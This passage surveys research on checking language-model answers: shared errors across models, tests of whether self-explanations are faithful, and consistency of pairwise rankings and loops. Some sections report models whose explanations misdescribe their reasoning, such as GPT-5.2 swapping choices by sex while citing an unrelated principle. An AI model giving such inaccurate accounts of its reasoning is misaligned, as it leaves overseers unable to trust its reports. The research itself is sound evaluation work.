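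The two models also shared many of their errors. Both were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Some overlap is likely even without shared misconceptions, because some questions are harder for every model.

Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with the Claude models is more specific because it looks at which wrong option each model chose. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same option on 10 of them (71%). The expected rate, based on how often each model wrongly chose each letter, was 38%. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the observed and expected rates were 67% and 31%. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, they were 50% and 27%, a difference that could be due to chance.

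These findings are less encouraging about using a second model as a check than Tan and colleagues' figure of 9.6%. The question format may explain part of the difference, since two models that both answer incorrectly are more likely to give the same wrong answer when they choose from a few options than when the question is open. A second model is probably most useful as a check when it answers in its own words, and agreement on a multiple-choice question is weaker evidence than it seems.

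### An ordering that nine models got wrong

Models can share an error when putting items in order, as one example shows. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested nine models on Bangladeshi customs rules that had changed over the years. For one question, the models had to put three duty-free baggage allowances for airline crew in chronological order, without seeing any dates or documents. The allowance was 100 US dollars in 2012, 300 in 2016 and 150 in 2025.

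All nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had reasoning switched on and answered 100, 150, 300. They put the amounts in order of size, apparently assuming that an allowance only goes up. Eight of the nine gave the correct order when they had the documents.

A check against pairwise claims would probably have missed this mistake. If a model assumes that allowances only rise, it will also put the 150-dollar allowance before the 300-dollar one when asked about that pair alone. Its three pairwise claims would then contain no loop and match its list. Sobhani and colleagues took only one answer from each model, so they didn't measure whether the error repeats. But a mistake that nine models share is unlikely to disappear when one of them writes the list again.

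Asking for a date may not help either. The researchers also asked what happened to the allowance nine years after it was set at 300 dollars in 2016. Gemini answered that it had risen to 400 dollars in 2024, and Qwen3.6-35B that it had risen to 500 dollars in 2023. Both answers are false, but neither contradicts the wrong list, because both rest on the same assumption as the list. Sampling this question several times might still have raised doubts, since a model that invents an amount may invent a different one each time. The models needed the documents for the order itself.

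## Whether a self-explanation describes how the answer was reached

Nine models put three customs allowances in the wrong order, and their answers apparently all rested on the assumption that an allowance only goes up. Asking a model to explain its order might reveal this assumption, but only if the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. An explanation used for another purpose may not need to meet this condition.

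A self-explanation can provide a second set of claims to compare with the answer. Suppose a model says the Mystic River is longer than the Bega, but its explanation gives a greater length for the Bega. The lengths contradict the answer whether or not the model used them to choose it. Cross-examination, the separate checking questions in chain-of-verification, and checks of claims against a listed ordering all work this way, without any insight into the model's workings.

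People also read explanations as reports of a model's reasoning, for example to find out why an answer is wrong or whether a patient's sex influenced a diagnosis. This use does require the explanation to be faithful. Methods such as Thought-ICS, which return to a faulty step and rewrite the solution from there, have the slightly different requirement that the written steps influence the answer, since otherwise rewriting them won't help.

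A faithful explanation can even be worse than an unfaithful one at exposing a mistake. If the model chose the Mystic because its name tends to appear near words like "longest", a faithful explanation would mention this and might give no lengths at all. An unfaithful explanation that gave the correct lengths would reveal the error. But if the model picks its facts to fit the answer, as Lehmann and colleagues suspected in some of their reasoning traces, the explanation will hide the error.

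### Removing the words a model calls important

Nobody can look up what really produced an answer, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models for explanations that make a prediction about the model's own behaviour. They used three kinds:

- The model edits a text so that it would give the opposite answer.
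- The model lists the words without which it couldn't answer, and a program blanks them out.
- The model blanks out those words itself.

The researchers then gave the altered text to the model in a new session, since in the original session the model might give the opposite answer just because the user had asked for it. "Unknown" was one of the possible answers. An edit passes if the answer changes as requested, and blanked-out words pass if the model can no longer answer.

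In one example, Llama 2 70B classified a review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly as negative and listed "awful" and "worst" as the important words, meaning those it couldn't do without. The explanation failed because the model still classified the review as negative with both words blanked out. But the reviewer also complained that the film seemed to be set in America and that its Australian hero had an Irish accent, so the two words may well have influenced the answer without being necessary for it.

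An explanation can also pass the consistency check while explaining little. When the same model was asked to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, it replaced nearly all of it with praise and called the film a "must-see". It then classified the new text as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful, although such an extensive rewrite doesn't show which words had made the original negative. A model can pass just by writing a recognizably positive review. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could succeed by imitating people well enough, without any knowledge of its own workings.

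The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. Llama 2 70B's edits passed consistently only on film reviews, and its lists of important words did well only on two other tasks. The much smaller Mistral 7B was the best at listing the important words in film reviews, and Falcon 40B was the best at blanking them out. These models date from 2023, so the results are only weak evidence of how faithful current models are.

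Madsen and colleagues also discarded every text that a model had classified wrongly, although wrong answers matter most for detecting errors. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) includes wrong answers, in a task where models decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It reports that explanations were only weakly faithful, and sometimes even less faithful when the answer was wrong.

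### Consistent outputs and inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these only compare a model's outputs with each other, and so don't measure faithfulness. The outputs can agree even if one process inside the model produces the answer and another produces the explanation. On this view, agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

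One study checked whether existing faithfulness tests agree with each other by running them on 11 open models and five tasks. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one test rated 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations as faithful and another rated 1% as faithful. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference between the explanations, because the first test evaluates explanations written after the answer and the second evaluates reasoning written before it.

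GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, is a clearer case because its answers hardly ever changed, whatever the researchers did to the prompt or the reasoning. It therefore scored 100% for faithfulness on a test that suggests an answer in the prompt and counts an explanation as unfaithful if the model follows the suggestion without mentioning it. It scored 0% on a test that plants a mistake in the model's reasoning and counts the reasoning as faithful only if the answer changes.

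Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that looks beyond the outputs. It estimates how much each token of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation, by hiding parts of the question and recording how the output probabilities change. If $a_j$ is the contribution of token $j$ to the answer and $e_j$ its contribution to the explanation, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}.$$

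The score is 1 if the contributions are in the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. If three tokens contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the score is about 0.46. On three of the tasks, the models' average scores were only between −0.21 and 0.35.

Parcalabescu and Frank don't claim that this measures faithfulness either. Even if the names of two rivers contribute most to both the answer and the explanation, the explanation could still misdescribe how the model compared them.

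### Edits too weak to change an answer

Another problem with tests that plant mistakes in a model's reasoning is that many of the mistakes don't matter to the conclusion. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) gives an example of a three-step chain of thought about wearing sandals in snow. The altered second step states that snow is warm and sticky, but the third still states that sandals will leave your feet cold and wet. A model that keeps its answer after this change may still be following the reasoning.

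Le and colleagues rated such changes from 0 (no effect on the reasoning) to 3 (clear support for a different answer). Gemini 3 Flash did most of the rating, after they checked its ratings of 96 altered chains of thought against a person's (a correlation of 0.89). They applied the scale to 16 sets of altered reasoning from an earlier study, which covered four small models and four multiple-choice benchmarks. In all 16 sets, more than half of the changes received a 0 or 1. For most of the models, fewer than 10% received a 3.

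A test that treats every unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness will make models look less faithful than they are, because some edits are too weak to change the answer. But weak edits don't explain every unchanged answer. On a set of science questions, even the strongest changes to the reasoning altered Llama 3 8B's answer only 29% of the time, while equally strong changes to the question altered it 84% of the time. The model seems to have relied more on the question than on its written reasoning, although the 29% figure is based on few examples.

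Edits to the question that were rated 0, such as paraphrases, shouldn't have changed the models' answers, but they often changed more than 20% of a model's answers. So when an answer changes after an edit, the content of the edit isn't necessarily the cause.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

A well-known older test puts a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. If the cue changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is unfaithful. Newer models mostly ignore such cues, so the test has little to measure, and Anthropic stopped using it with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

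Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, replaced it with a test of whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They are interested in whether an explanation describes the reasoning accurately, Mayne and colleagues write, even if it played no part in producing the answer. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
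2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. A model acting as the observer predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers compare its answer with the predictions.

They score the explanations by how much of the possible improvement they deliver. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of the predictions without explanations and $A_1$ the accuracy with them, the score is

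$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 6/20, or 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and moral dilemmas. Five models made the predictions, and at least three of them were also among the 18. Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction accuracy, with scores of 11–37%.

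Any plausible explanation might help, regardless of its source, so the researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the average scores for three models from each family.

| Family | Model's own explanation (%) | Another model's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
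| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

Models' own explanations helped predictors more than outside models' explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage seems real but small. Outside models' explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was available to a model that had seen only the question and the answer.

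The remaining advantage could come from something other than introspection. Most of these models reason before they answer, and could draw on that reasoning when they explain themselves. The Gemma models, which don't reason first, had the smallest advantage. Even without observing its own processing, a model that has learned to treat chest pain as the main sign of heart disease might both rely on it and mention it.

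Depending on the model, 5–15% of the explanations misled all five predictors into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, and did not mention sex. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

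Scores also varied widely by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Even a perfect explanation couldn't score 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimate that this limits Qwen3-32B to 78%, but it scored 36%, so inconsistent answers account for less than half of its shortfall from 100%.

This test would be hard to use on comparisons between rivers or mountains, because the observer may need information that the explanation doesn't give. In an example Mayne and colleagues discuss, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict the model's answer when it is next asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer also needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight. A wrong prediction might then be due to that missing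 estimate rather than an unfaithful explanation.

### Skills that models can't describe

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a general reason to doubt self-explanations. A model writes them the same way it writes any other text, with no special access to how it made its prediction. The claim about access is slightly overstated, since Gemma's activations after an answer contained information about which mistakes it would later flag. But information about how good an answer is doesn't explain how the model reached it.

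Small models do poorly when asked to describe something they have just learned. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to choose moves in a board game without writing out any reasoning. The game was invented, so the models couldn't have read about it. Its main rule was that a piece could capture only from certain squares. The models got better at choosing moves, but when asked to explain them, they typically gave reasons that didn't fit the rules.

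Correct explanations were not always evidence of insight either. In another task, a model had to look up two numbers in a table and add them, although the instructions never mentioned addition. After training, it often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed that rule about as often before training. The experiment is limited because training a model to produce only moves can damage its ability to explain anything. Larger models with broader training might do better.

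Developers can also train models to explain themselves. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that inserts something into a prompt and rewards the model for mentioning the insertion if, and only if, it changed the answer. The researchers relate this method to an existing measure, the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset. If insertions change 20 of 100 answers, and the model mentions them in 15 of those 20 cases and in 10 of the other 80, the correlation is 0.58. A model that mentioned insertions equally often whether or not they changed the answer would score 0, so it couldn't do well by mentioning everything.

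Parcalabescu and Frank's objection also applies here, because the reward depends only on outputs. A model could learn which kinds of insertion usually change answers and mention those.

### Did the model use the ordering it lists?

A model can make pairwise claims that seem to come from a full ranking without having used one. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", which together fixed the order of up to 1,024 people, then asked whether one of the two people at the ends was in front of the other.

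A model could answer without working through the whole chain. Each person in the middle appears in two statements, and the person at either end appears in only one. If Amy's only statement puts her in front of someone, she must be at the front of the line, and that statement is enough to answer the question. Jiang and Zhai point out that a correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model rebuilt the order. Questions about two people in the middle would rule out this particular shortcut.

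The models' answers also depended on the wording and order of the statements. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly. When the researchers reworded some of the statements, for example as "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffled them, it answered both versions correctly only 57% of the time. If GPT-4.1 had correctly rebuilt the order of the people from both versions, it would have answered both correctly, so it often must have failed on at least one.

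Reasoning largely removed the problem for lines of 4 to 1,024 people. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered more than 99% of both the original and the reworded questions correctly, averaged over these lengths. With 2,048 people, it still got 94% of the original questions right, but only 65% of the reworded ones.

These prompts supplied all the facts, but when a model has to rely on memory, it may not build an ordering at all. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to compare things. Most people know at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster because they have a rough sense of where each belongs on a scale of size. But someone who learns that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe has to work through the steps to conclude that Leo is taller than Zoe.

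The two methods should produce opposite patterns of mistakes. Items farther apart on a learned scale are easier to tell apart, whereas items farther apart in a chain of statements take more steps to compare, with more chances to go wrong. Russin and colleagues found both patterns in 15 of 18 language models. Accuracy rose with distance when the models compared things they had learned about, such as the populations of countries, and fell when they compared invented people whose order the prompt supplied.

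This suggests that models often answer questions about familiar entities from a rough sense of rank. If so, an ordering the model lists would be a new answer from the same source, not a record of how it made its earlier claims. The ordering could still contradict those claims, but both would probably share errors about close neighbours, and a wrong claim about close neighbours also creates few or no loops. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that recalled slightly wrong populations and compared them would also do better on countries with very different populations.

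Memory can also override the facts in a prompt. Russin and colleagues trained small networks on items in one order, then gave them prompts with the order reversed. Without reasoning, the networks mostly used the trained order for items that weren't next to each other. They used the prompt's order only after enough reasoning steps. If language models do the same, an explanation might cite the facts in the prompt when the answer came from memory.

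Settling such questions would require looking inside the model. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Lindsey, a researcher at the company, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that improving and deploying tools that inspect a model's activations has become more urgent, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

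## Whether a consistent ranking is a correct one

A model's stated ranking can be useful even if the model never used it to make its comparisons, as long as the ranking is mostly correct. Consistent claims can still be false, so anyone using consistency checks needs to know whether models that contradict themselves less also tend to rank more accurately.

### Loops and accuracy

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* measured both properties in four models that compared summaries for coherence. Eight programs had written the summaries, so each model's choices also ranked the programs, and the paper compared that ranking with one from human ratings. The last column is calculated from Kendall's τ.

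| Model | Triples in a loop | τ with the human ranking | Pairs of programs in the human order, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 0.571 | 22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 0.714 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.2% | 0.643 | 23 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 0.071 | 15 |

The model with the most loops ranked the programs worst, but the one with the fewest wasn't the best, and the top three differ by only one or two pairs. Mistral Small's choices were far from random. Its loop rate of 4.1%, which corresponds to an average coefficient of about 0.89, is well below the 25% expected from coin tosses. But its ranking was barely closer to the human one than a random ranking would be, so its choices apparently reflected some other standard. Position bias may be part of the explanation, because the researchers asked about each pair three times and so can't have shown both orders equally often.

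Liu and colleagues tested ten models on three tasks: comparing summaries, comparing documents by their relevance to a query, and ordering events in stories. Their figures allow a rough comparison of two warning signs, loops in a model's rankings and answers that change when the two items are swapped. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between freedom from loops and agreement with human answers is about 0.5 for summaries, 0.5 for documents and −0.1 for events. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.) The correlations between how often a model's answer stays the same after a swap and agreement with human answers are about 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5.

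Of the three tasks, ordering events is the most similar to comparing birth dates. Phi-3-mini was the most consistent model on this task, with no loops in 97.2% of sets of five events, but the least accurate, at 60.2%. Ten older models are too few for precise correlations, but the results favour swapping the order over looking for loops. Liu and colleagues also found that having no loops was closely related to sample agreement, so counting loops may partly repeat what a checker could learn by asking the same question several times.

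There is better evidence for loops when several models judge the same items. *Who can we trust?* extends the Bradley–Terry model, giving each item $i$ a strength $s_i$ and each judge $k$ a scale $c_k$. The probability that judge $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)/c_k}}.$$

A judge with a small $c_k$ responds strongly to differences between items, and its choices count for more. The researchers estimated the strengths and scales from the comparisons, without human labels. The judges that this method rated as reliable tended to have fewer loops, and the combined rankings were better than those that weighted all judges equally. However, the method weights each judge by how well it fits the shared ranking, so if most judges make the same mistake, it could give those judges more weight.

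### Consistency within a run and between runs

Comparisons can form loops even when they stay the same across runs, as an earlier example showed. They can also be free of loops within each run but give a different ranking every time. Pokharel and colleagues illustrate the second case with a method that shuffles the candidates in each run and reports comparisons that fit the shuffled order. Comparing runs can reveal this problem, but the coefficient of consistency can't.

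They tested three small models on records of people seeking housing support in St. Louis (325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people) and on 500 emergency patients in Boston. Each model compared a random 40% of the pairs in each group, and a program turned the answers into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the process with a new random selection of pairs. Each cell of the table shows the average coefficient of consistency, followed by Kendall's τ between the two rankings.

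| Group | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.867 / 0.880 | 0.815 / 0.885 | 0.793 / 0.930 |
| Young people | 0.917 / 0.923 | 0.851 / 0.887 | 0.839 / 0.925 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900 / 0.895 | 0.839 / 0.896 | 0.819 / 0.897 |

Llama leads in consistency and Qwen in stability in all three groups and among single adults. Qwen's lead over Llama in stability is substantial for families, where its two rankings disagreed on 3.5% of pairs and Llama's on 6%. For young people and emergency patients, the two models' stability scores differ by only about 0.002.

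The stability score also depends on how many pairs the model compares. Two rankings can differ because the model changed its answers or because each run used different pairs. In a simulation with 30 items, agreement between runs rose from about 0.55 with a fifth of the pairs to 1 with all of them, although the comparisons were no better. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend first comparing every pair in a small sample. More comparisons won't fix the contradictions if the coefficient is low, but they are the remedy if it is high and the rankings vary.

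Neither score measures whether a ranking is correct. In the simulations, a higher coefficient went with a more accurate ranking, but the true order determined which item was more likely to win each comparison, so the mistakes were random. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. A model that ranked patients by age alone would get perfect scores on both. The researchers had nurses' urgency ratings for the emergency patients but didn't report how well the models' rankings matched them.

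The models also occasionally contradicted themselves within a single response, naming one person on the line for their decision but arguing for the other in their explanation. These contradictions don't lower either score, because the researchers had another model work out the final decision.

### Close pairs and far pairs

Confusing the longest river with the shortest harms a ranking much more than confusing two rivers of nearly equal length. In the Bradley–Terry model with a single judge, the stronger of two items wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is their difference in strength. If $\Delta$ is 0.1, the stronger item wins 52% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is only weak evidence of a mistake. If $\Delta$ is 3, the stronger item wins 95% of the time, and a verdict for the weaker one is strong evidence of a mistake.

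Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that most measures of consistency mainly reflect close pairs, which affect the ranking least. They had six small models compare 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality, showing the models each pair in both orders. They then ranked each set from the models' choices and compared the rankings with human ratings. They defined close pairs as the quarter with the smallest gaps in human ratings, and far pairs as the quarter with the largest.

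The table shows how well each measure predicted ranking accuracy across the 12 combinations of model and text collection. The p-values are adjusted because the researchers tested five measures.

| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice in both orders, far pairs | +0.897 | 0.001 |
| Same choice in both orders, all pairs | +0.559 | 0.198 |
| Same choice in both orders, close pairs | +0.245 | 0.892 |
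| Changed choices that favoured the first text | +0.126 | 0.892 |
| Intransitive triples | −0.608 | 0.174 |

A very inconsistent judge can still rank fairly well, as Gemma 3 4B did on the school texts. It made the same choice in both orders for only 9% of close pairs and 46% of far ones. When its choice changed, it had almost always picked the first text both times. Counting these pairs as ties cancelled out the bias, and the remaining choices gave a ranking that correlated at 0.676 with the teachers' ratings. GPT-5.4 nano made the same choice in both orders for 78% of all pairs, compared with Gemma's 22%, but its ranking was hardly better, at 0.691.

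The other measures may still be useful. With 12 data points, a moderate correlation is hard to confirm, and the correlation for intransitive triples would have had a p-value of about 0.04 if the researchers had tested it alone. Once changed choices counted as ties, the reported rate of loops was 0.0% for every model. Instead, in most of the intransitive triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. That needn't be a contradiction, because someone who can't tell 70 km from 73 km, or 73 km from 76 km, may still be able to tell 70 km from 76 km.

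The high correlation for far pairs also depends on the human ratings. A model that judges texts by a different standard from the teachers' will find some of the teachers' far pairs hard to separate, so its consistency on those pairs partly measures whether it shares their standard. Without an answer key, a checker would have to estimate distances from the model's own ranking, and consistency on far pairs chosen that way would probably predict accuracy less well.

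Circular triads can also be more common among items close in quality, but this depends on the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had models compare answers from three chatbots at a time. GPT-4 Turbo's choices were circular in 4.0% of cases when the chatbots differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21–23% however much the chatbots differed, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. A model that contradicts itself as often on clearly different items as on similar ones may not be able to tell the items apart at all.

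Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of triples that formed a loop stayed about the same as the number of people grew, and concluded that their models' errors did not depend on distance in the usual way. But they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets of the same group. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole group, so the expected share would stay the same whatever caused the loops.

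Newer models are also less accurate on close pairs. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 compared scientific candidates on a property. Its accuracy was near chance when the values were similar and about 65% when they were furthest apart. Even a large gap doesn't make a comparison trustworthy if the model has learned little about the subject.

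### Several orderings at once

A loop can also arise without random mistakes. Suppose a model answers each question from one of three orderings, chosen at random: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Each ordering is consistent, but A comes before B in two of them, B before C in two, and C before A in two. If someone asks every question many times and keeps the majority answers, those answers form a loop. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in 1785.

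Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether seven open models each follow a single ordering. The models compared 50 items on each of four topics: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. If a model follows one ordering with random noise, and it usually puts A before B and B before C, it should put A before C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the prompt were held fixed.

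The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every answer comes from one of up to five orderings. In most cases, this model predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

Matters of judgement may have no single correct ranking. Human answers to the car dilemmas also fitted several orderings. One, with a weight of 59%, favoured children and pregnant women, and another, with a weight of 26%, favoured people such as doctors and executives. A loop in a model's answers to such questions may come from mixing standards that different people would defend, and removing the loop means choosing between those standards.

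On factual questions, by contrast, every loop contains at least one false claim, however many orderings produced it. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th largest US city, so all three were wrong. Triples involving Denver broke the rule 13.8% of the time, against 5.7% for the average triple, so the contradictions did help identify a city the model was unsure about. But a single ordering isn't evidence of knowledge. Chawla and colleagues suggest that when ranking half-lives, models with partial knowledge switched between orderings, while those with none settled on one uninformative ranking.

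Multiple orderings can't explain every loop. Gemma 4 31B's moral choices broke the rule more often than random noise would explain, yet the fit found only one ordering. The fit also pooled answers to prompts with different wordings and orders, so some of the orderings may reflect the prompt rather than different standards.

Evidence from larger models is less favourable to the idea. *Do large language models rank moral values?* covers 60 sets of moral choices that five models, including GPT-5.2, made without reasoning. A mixture of rankings fitted 13 of the sets. In 36 sets, the options the model preferred in each pair were consistent with a single ranking, but this test is easier to pass because it ignores the strength of the preferences. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or which triples violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

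Averaging can hide this instability. When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all its sets, four of the five models had rankings without loops. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Anyone using contradictions to judge reliability should therefore look for them before averaging.

### Weighting contradictions by distance

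A checker can give more weight to contradictions between entities that are far apart. If $r_i$ is entity $i$'s position in the model's list, one simple score is

$$W = \frac{\sum_{\text{contradicted pairs}} |r_i - r_j|}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}} |r_i - r_j|}.$$

For the five rivers from earlier, the distances in rank between all pairs add up to 20. If the list is correct, a claim that E is longer than A scores 4/20, or 20%, while a claim that D is longer than C scores 1/20, or 5%. Without weights, each would count as 10%. Counting circular triads has a similar effect, since a reversed claim about two entities forms more loops when more entities lie between them.

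Positions in a list are only a rough guide to how far apart two items are, because neighbours may differ by 5 km or 500 km. Lengths or dates from separate prompts are a better guide, if the model can supply them. Weighting makes sense for someone who needs a good overall ranking, but someone who wants to know which of two similar rivers is longer still needs the right answer for that pair.

Changing the order of the names in each question matters even when the model's answers contain no loops. Suppose a program names each pair of rivers in the order they appear in its file, and the model always picks the first name. Its answers then form a perfectly consistent ranking that only copies the order of the file. Asking each question in both orders reveals this, because every answer changes.

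Rewording a comparison may not be enough to expose a wrong ranking. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes regardless of the prompt's phrasing or language, but often gave inconsistent results when substantially different prompts relied on the same information. This supports asking for a list or separate numbers instead of rephrasing the comparison.

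If the claims and the list still agree, a checker can look up a random sample of the unflagged pairs. If all 20 pairs in a sample are correct, the error rate among the unflagged pairs is probably below 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% would take a sample of about 60 pairs, all correct.
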